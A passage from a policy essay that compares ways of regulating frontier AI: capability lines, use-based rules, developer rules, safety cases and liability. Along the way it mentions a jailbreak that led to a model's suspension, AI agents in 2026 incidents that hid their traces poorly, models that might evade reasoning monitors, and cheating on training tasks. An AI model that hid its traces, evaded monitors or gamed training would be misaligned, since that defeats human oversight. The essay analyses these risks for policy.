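The episode ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

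The order was meant to restrict a capability, since officials feared that a jailbroken Fable could hack as well as Mythos. But it named two models and set no threshold, so other developers couldn't use it to tell whether their own models were at risk. It also did little about internal use, because American employees could apparently keep using both models.

The order showed that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, but the process for deciding whether to stop it was weak. War on the Rocks blames the lack of any trusted, standard way to assess the jailbreak claim and choose a proportionate remedy. Two days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable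 5* (2026) accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. By Anthropic's account, the Fable jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. If officials had agreed to such a scale beforehand, the two sides could at least have argued about the score before 12 June.

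### Enforcement in the British and American bills

ControlAI's draft of the British superintelligence bill would give enforcement powers to the home secretary, who could delegate them to a public authority. The home secretary would designate major suppliers of compute, and each would have to keep a register of its customers, how much compute they get and, as far as the supplier knows, what they use it for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of committing an offence under the bill.

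Designated suppliers would also file regular returns naming customers that have more than a set share of their capacity. Using a share is a mistake because whether a customer is reported would depend on the supplier's size. If the threshold were 5%, a supplier with 50,000 chips would have to name a customer with 10,000 of them (20%), but a supplier with 500,000 chips would not (2%). A threshold set as a fixed amount of compute would treat the two cases alike. The home secretary could still find a customer missing from the returns by asking for the full register, but would need a reason to look.

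Developers would have to take precautions against improving the precursor skills, which include hacking and manipulation. They would filter their training data, avoid rewarding those skills during training, and watch for other abilities that might carry over to them. The penalty for ignoring these rules is a fine, but the published draft mistakenly attaches it to the subsection on the home secretary's duty to review the rules.

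Ignoring the precautions could also help convict someone of a much more serious crime. Section 7 covers both intentional development of a superintelligence and *reckless* disregard of the risk of developing one or facilitating its development. If someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes a substantial risk. If that person also broke a relevant precaution rule at the time, the breach establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

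The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, that is up to £2 billion plus about £2.7 million a day. The court would also have to order that the model, its training data and the relevant hardware be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

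Inspectors could enter business premises and test any AI system they found there. They could bar the company from watching the test or keeping a record of it, which would make it harder for developers to train later models to pass. The home secretary could suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that someone was breaking the law, or was likely to, and that continuing it posed a material risk.

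An emergency direction would go further, because it wouldn't require a breach. It would require only that a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security and that the direction was necessary to limit the risk. The direction could last six months, and the home secretary could renew it. It would have to state the evidence, which is an improvement on the Fable letter. By Anthropic's account, that letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

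The powers largely do not extend abroad. Activities carried out entirely abroad are not an offence on their own, so a company that does everything in California would not be covered. A company that trains its model in Texas but runs the project from London might be, because the draft counts organisational steps as well as computation.

The Sanders–Casar bill would instead create a federal department with its own safety rules and review process. A specialised department seems better suited to the work than a home secretary with many other responsibilities, but would need time to recruit people who can test frontier models. The American penalties are lower, at up to 20 years in prison in some cases, but they would matter more in practice because most leading developers are in the United States.

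### Outside auditors

A government short of experts could rely on private auditors, as it does for company accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that they use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. They would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, how it protects them from theft and how its managers make decisions about safety. They would need to interview staff and have access to the inside of models, training records and figures on compute use.

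The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. At the highest level, AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not feasible yet.

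AAL-2 might be enough for a licensing regime, in which developers want approval and have a reason to cooperate. Under a ban with long prison sentences, a developer that had crossed the line would have a strong reason to hide it. Legislators would therefore want AAL-4, which nobody can provide.

It is difficult for auditors to be independent when the company they audit pays them. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and AI companies. A supervisory body could withdraw auditors' accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work, helped write the proposal, so they have a stake in the idea as well as expertise.

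Audit results can also go out of date within days, because models and the software around them keep changing. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would therefore need automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

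In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. They were responding to a weakness in earlier arrangements. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Anthropic is paying for the work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR was a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said that the company had begun giving a METR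 team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

The main dispute has been over who controls publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, while it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text.

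OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. They can see some of the material its researchers see, including unfinished models, source code and training data, but each has a limited assignment.

| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a separate assessment of its monitoring |
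| Transluce | Six weeks on site, to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It also decides which employees Apollo may talk to. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

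Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work. That criticism seems fair, since these assessors, unlike employees, can't pursue a problem beyond the agreed models, periods and questions.

Staff also need to feel safe talking to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. ControlAI's draft would require secure channels for whistleblowers and make retaliation a crime.

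None of these published arrangements gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A regulator could increase that influence by making a licence depend on the evaluator's report.

### What one state can verify about another

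If one country enforces a ban, developers can move to another, so the strictest proposals depend on international agreement. Governments would then have to check each other's compliance, often with less access than Apollo has at OpenAI.

Large training runs are hard to hide. If an H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a developer who wants to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 12,900 chips working without pause. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, the chips draw 18 megawatts, roughly as much as 15,000 American homes. In practice the developer would need more chips, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Satellites can spot the construction of a large data centre, and power companies know who uses the electricity. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could track many of the chips from the factory.

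At 10²⁴ operations, where MIRI's proposed ban begins, the same calculation gives about 130 chips and 180 kilowatts. Those chips would fit in one room of an ordinary data centre. Satellites alone would not be enough, so MIRI's treaty needs on-site inspectors and monitored facilities.

Inspectors who find the chips still have to establish what the chips are being used for. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart because the model generates a lot of text while it trains. A developer could declare each training run and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors could then pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and check that the result closely matches the second copy. This would test whether the declaration was true, but it would not reveal an undeclared run somewhere else.

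Capability is harder to verify than any of this. Inspectors would need to run the other country's best model, with a good scaffold and enough computing time, and a government would be reluctant to allow that for a military system. It might hand over a weaker version instead. A digital fingerprint of the weights could show that the tested model was the one on a particular server, but it couldn't rule out the existence of a stronger one. Even with an honest test, it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks it.

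Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem by counting material, so inspectors don't have to judge whether a country's scientists could design a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on site. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 15, it should have 105. If inspectors find 104, they investigate whether the missing kilogram reflects a measurement error or a theft.

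Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because inspectors can count them. Model weights are different, because a thief can copy them without removing anything from the inventory. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same. Inspectors can wipe surfaces to find traces of secret enrichment, but a secret training run leaves no such residue.

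States that made an agreement could therefore verify a limit on compute much better than a limit on capability. The agreement would still need a margin for small, hidden runs.

### Models that anyone can download

All these methods work best while a model stays on its developer's servers. Some developers publish their models' weights, and in 2026 the best of these open models trailed the frontier by about four months. If a regulator withdrew a leading model in January, an open model of similar overall ability might be available in May. A British emergency direction could last longer than those four months. The gap may be wider for particular skills, so a regulator would need to test open models for the specific danger.

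Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A government can order websites to remove the model, and a register of compute customers might help it find someone running thousands of copies, but it would probably miss a person running one copy on a rented server. Regulators can reliably control a model only before it is published, and an American regulator has no authority over a developer in another country. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls for much the same reason.

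This problem had already come up in the Fable case. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that wrote the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests, and it came from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. A letter from Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable, but Commerce had no comparable way to switch off copies of an open model on other people's computers.

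## Would another basis for regulation work better?

A capability line requires a regulator to define an ability, test for it and find the systems that have it. Legislators could avoid some of this by basing rules on how people use AI, which companies develop it, or whether a developer can show that its system is safe. They could also let companies build what they like and make them pay for any harm.

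### Regulating uses

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expected its effects on society to take decades, because a better model changes little until companies turn it into products and people adopt them. They described AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argued that staying in control didn't require drastic policies.

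Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. A model might run an electricity grid better than any engineer, but it can't cause a blackout unless it has access to the controls. A regulator could therefore leave the model itself unregulated and require the grid company to monitor it, restrict its access and install circuit breakers that cut it off. A published summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists all three among the essay's methods of control. *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, also claims that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If this is right, systems on either side of a capability line might be about equally dangerous, and what people had connected them to would matter more.

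*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) also objects that such a line would burden the wrong people. It points out that limits on releases fall on the companies that make a tool, not on the criminals who misuse it, and can deprive everyone else of its benefits. The paper favors investing instead in *resilience*, or society's ability to withstand an attack. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover its records whichever model the attacker used.

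Rules about deployment would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded part of this a month later in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they think known safeguards outside the model would have prevented the attack. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, to invest more in such safeguards, and to follow standards for how they govern themselves. Because those standards would apply to developers, this position is no longer purely use-based.

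They still think the incidents support their view that change is gradual, because the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is fair evidence about the agents of 2026 but weaker evidence about more capable agents, which might hide their traces better.

Testing before deployment has gaps too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that, once staff began using it, failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not found. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. A supporter of use-based rules could say that only real use revealed the failures. A supporter of a capability line could answer that this use was inside the company, where rules for customers don't apply.

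Use-based rules can also be burdensome. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules would also be poor protection against a model that had learned in training to deceive people, because its users could rarely detect the deception.

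A legislator could close part of the gap by treating dangerous tests as a regulated use. For example, the law could ban testing an agent's hacking ability on a computer connected to the internet. This looks practical, since OpenAI now says that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. But a student who tests a weak agent on her laptop poses little risk. To exempt her, the legislator would have to say which agents are capable enough to pose a serious risk.

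### Regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build AI models, so that the law doesn't have to define a dangerous model. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and expect those firms' spending to change more slowly than their models.

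They compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A pill already on sale rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later, so a regulator can approve the product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. The safety of an AI model likewise depends on monitoring and security that the company must maintain.

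Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a monitoring system. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons can get it from a weaker model. Testing each model separately would miss this, but a regulator who supervised the whole company could ask about it.

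Spending is also easier to count than compute. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the law counts the operations that generated the data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that keep learning after release. If states answered these questions differently, a model could be regulated in one state but not in another.

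Their best argument against a capability line is that it gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. A spending threshold removes that incentive, because a company above it has to comply whatever it finds. Outside evaluators could look instead, but they rely on companies for access.

The spending rule still needs a definition of general AI. The sample statute counts only research meant to produce models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and show adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical person's. A company that spent $2 billion on driverless cars would probably be exempt, but it might not be if it trained its driving model on language so that the model could reason about unusual situations. Misclassifying a company would matter less than under a ban, provided the duties were light. Ball and Ramakrishnan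 don't settle what the duties would be, and the options range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

Companies could be required to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of their models. Nobody would then have to decide whether an updated model counts as new. This would help with cases like Claude Mythos Preview, a name that covered two versions of very different strength.

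A company might try to escape the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms the split would be easy to spot. Small developers are a harder problem. A start-up could download a powerful open model and spend $2 million, or 0.2% of the threshold, on further training to make it better at hacking. Another could train a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one.

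Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. A separate rule could cover the developers of these systems if there were only a few, but they doubt the number would stay small. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. They warn strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty.

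A spending threshold works only while dangerous capabilities are expensive to develop. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that ever-larger training runs made AI development relatively easy for regulators to follow because each run needed scarce chips and energy. If cheaper methods become more important, a rule for large companies will miss more of the dangerous systems. A capability line would cover the start-up with the hacking model, but a regulator would still have to find it.

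The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI developers, like the one for American stockbrokers. According to Lawfare, its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics worry that industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. The organisation would also have to decide whether any systems are too dangerous for its members to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule triggered by clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable, if legislators wrote it cautiously.

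### Regulating by demonstrated safety

The law could require a developer to explain convincingly why its AI is safe enough before going ahead. Safety-critical industries have historically used such explanations, called safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Under such a law, a regulator wouldn't need to decide whether the AI was general, autonomous or superintelligent.

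In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation during frontier reinforcement learning runs. But it doubts that developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its training tasks. They should test their sandboxes by having partly trained models attack them, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. A monitor should be able to pause a run automatically before it causes harm. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review the safety case, each with a veto. The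 managers responsible for the run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

This would still require a line, but in a different place. OpenAI's requirement applies to "frontier" runs, so somebody has to decide which runs those are. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise addresses frontier developers and leaves out companies that build products on their models. A legislator could ask everyone for a safety case, and the maker of a chess engine would need to write only a page explaining that the engine can only return moves. But the agency would receive thousands of such pages and soon want to exempt systems below some level of compute or capability.

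Regulation based on safety arguments would also depend on capability. miclchen explains in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* that the simplest kind of safety argument is that the model lacks the abilities a catastrophe would require. A regulator has to test the model's capabilities to check that argument. A more capable model needs an argument based on its safeguards, so the law's demands would still change at some level of capability.

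*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's later proposal for shared capability thresholds leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a developer would pass it.

Using the line to decide who must write a safety case, instead of whom to prosecute, is still useful because mistakes would do less harm. Legislators could therefore set a low, crude threshold for requiring one. For superintelligence, the approach might amount to a ban, because a strict regulator would reject every safety case if nobody could explain convincingly how people would control such a system.

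That depends on who reviews the safety case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the managers with a veto work for the developer. OpenAI also said in September that the international standards it was proposing would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Supporters of a legal line have good reason to want an outside reviewer. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. Requiring a regulator to approve the safety case would create a licence much like the one Aguirre proposes for systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable.

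### Liability after harm

A legislator who distrusts all these definitions could instead make developers pay for harm after it occurs. A court would have to establish what happened and who caused it, but not whether the system was general or autonomous.

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. It saves the company $40 million in expected damages, so the company should buy it even if no regulator requires it. Companies also know their own systems better than legislators do, and can look for the cheapest safeguard that works.

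This incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause $500 billion of damage, and a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of this from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard is worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the company, which can't lose more than it has. A company that considered only its own losses wouldn't buy it. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers could cover.

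Compensation can't make up for irreversible harm. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and an engineered virus could kill millions of people before a trial began. Liability also responds weakly to near misses. Narayanan and Kapoor call the harm from the 2026 incidents relatively small, so the damages might also be small, even if the incidents revealed a much greater danger.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have combined liability with duties that applied before any harm occurred. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose failure to meet these duties caused such harm. But the bill also relied on a compute threshold, since it applied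 only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Another option is to reward developers for meeting safety standards by protecting them from some lawsuits. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a plan by Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author, in which private bodies licensed by the government would set the standards. Meeting them would be voluntary, and developers that did so would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse. This could lead companies to adopt safeguards before anyone is hurt, but if the standards were weak, the plan would remove the deterrent of lawsuits and replace it with little.

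### Objections to a ban on superintelligence

Figueiredo reported that the British government won't back Sobel's ban because it doesn't think the ban is the "right approach". Other critics argue that a ban would cost too much, or that nobody can define what it forbids.

An essay in the online magazine Persuasion makes both arguments in reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty. Its writer accepts that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but asks whether that is a reason to give up systems that could quickly develop vaccines. A ban might also deny people help with climate change or an approaching asteroid.

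ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute answer that specialised tools would stay legal. That works for the vaccine example if a specialised biological model is good enough, but it works less well for discoveries that require knowledge of many fields. The loss also depends on how much is banned. The Institute's ban would leave every system short of superintelligence legal, whereas MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would stop much more. The Institute also presents its ban as a delay until scientists and the public are satisfied. If a vaccine arrived ten years late, people would die in the meantime, but people could still invent it, whereas no one could recover from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

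The Persuasion writer says that intelligence, like beauty, is a matter of subjective judgement, and points out that a model that passes the bar exam may not be competent to practise law. This is a good objection to the American bills, which compare AI with people. It works less well against the British draft, which defines superintelligence by the damage it could do and lists skills, such as hacking, that testers can observe. The writer also wants independent experts to test and approve at least the more powerful systems, but those experts would need a way to decide which systems those are.

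The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is also concerned about definitions, though in laws on frontier models generally rather than in a ban specifically. It worries that legal definitions will diverge, and wants Congress to have a federal standards centre develop one that is based on capabilities and changes over time, so it doesn't regard capability definitions as unworkable. But a changing definition would suit reporting duties better than a criminal ban.

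The Persuasion writer doubts that AI could improve itself without limit, because nearly all real processes eventually level off. Even if AI's improvement does, it could level off far above human ability. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The writer is also reassured that people can read a chatbot's reasoning. But models could learn to evade this check, which is why OpenAI's training guidelines advise hiding the reasoning from automated graders.

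Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he ranks the risk of extinction from AI with the risk that aliens will land tomorrow. Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10–20%. If Kaplan is right, almost any lost benefit would outweigh the reduction in risk from a ban, but if Hinton is right, a ban could be worthwhile even if the losses were very large. Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, which is one reason they prefer measures that would help in either case.

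Competition with China is a separate problem, because a ban in one country may only change who builds superintelligence first. Ball and Ramakrishnan are uncertain how large America's lead over authoritarian rivals is, and which rules would erode or protect it. Supporters of a ban propose international agreements to address this problem. Stan reports that the letter to Burnham from British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asks him to build "a coalition of the willing" and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a deal. A coalition without China would not solve the problem. MIRI's draft treaty addresses it more directly by making China one of the two leading parties, but this works only if China agrees to join.

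### The bases compared

Legislators can combine these approaches, as California does when it applies a compute threshold and a revenue test to developers.

| Basis | What the law must define | What someone must measure | When the rule takes effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The regulated activities, such as hiring | How well and how safely the system does that job | Usually when someone deploys the system | Harm during training and testing; uses nobody foresaw |
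| Developer | Advanced AI research and a spending limit | Annual spending | Before training, if planned spending counts | Small developers, copied models and cheap further training |
| Demonstrated safety | Who must make the case and how much risk is acceptable | The system's capabilities and how well the safeguards work | Before a training run or release | Developers outside the rule; dangers missing from the safety case |
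| Liability | The harm that counts and the standard of care | The damage and who caused it | After harm, though the threat of paying may deter it earlier | Irreversible harm; damage too large for the company to pay for |
| Capability line | The restricted capability | The best performance that testers can elicit | Once a model exists to test, or earlier if the law uses a proxy | Abilities that tests fail to reveal; dangers nobody listed |
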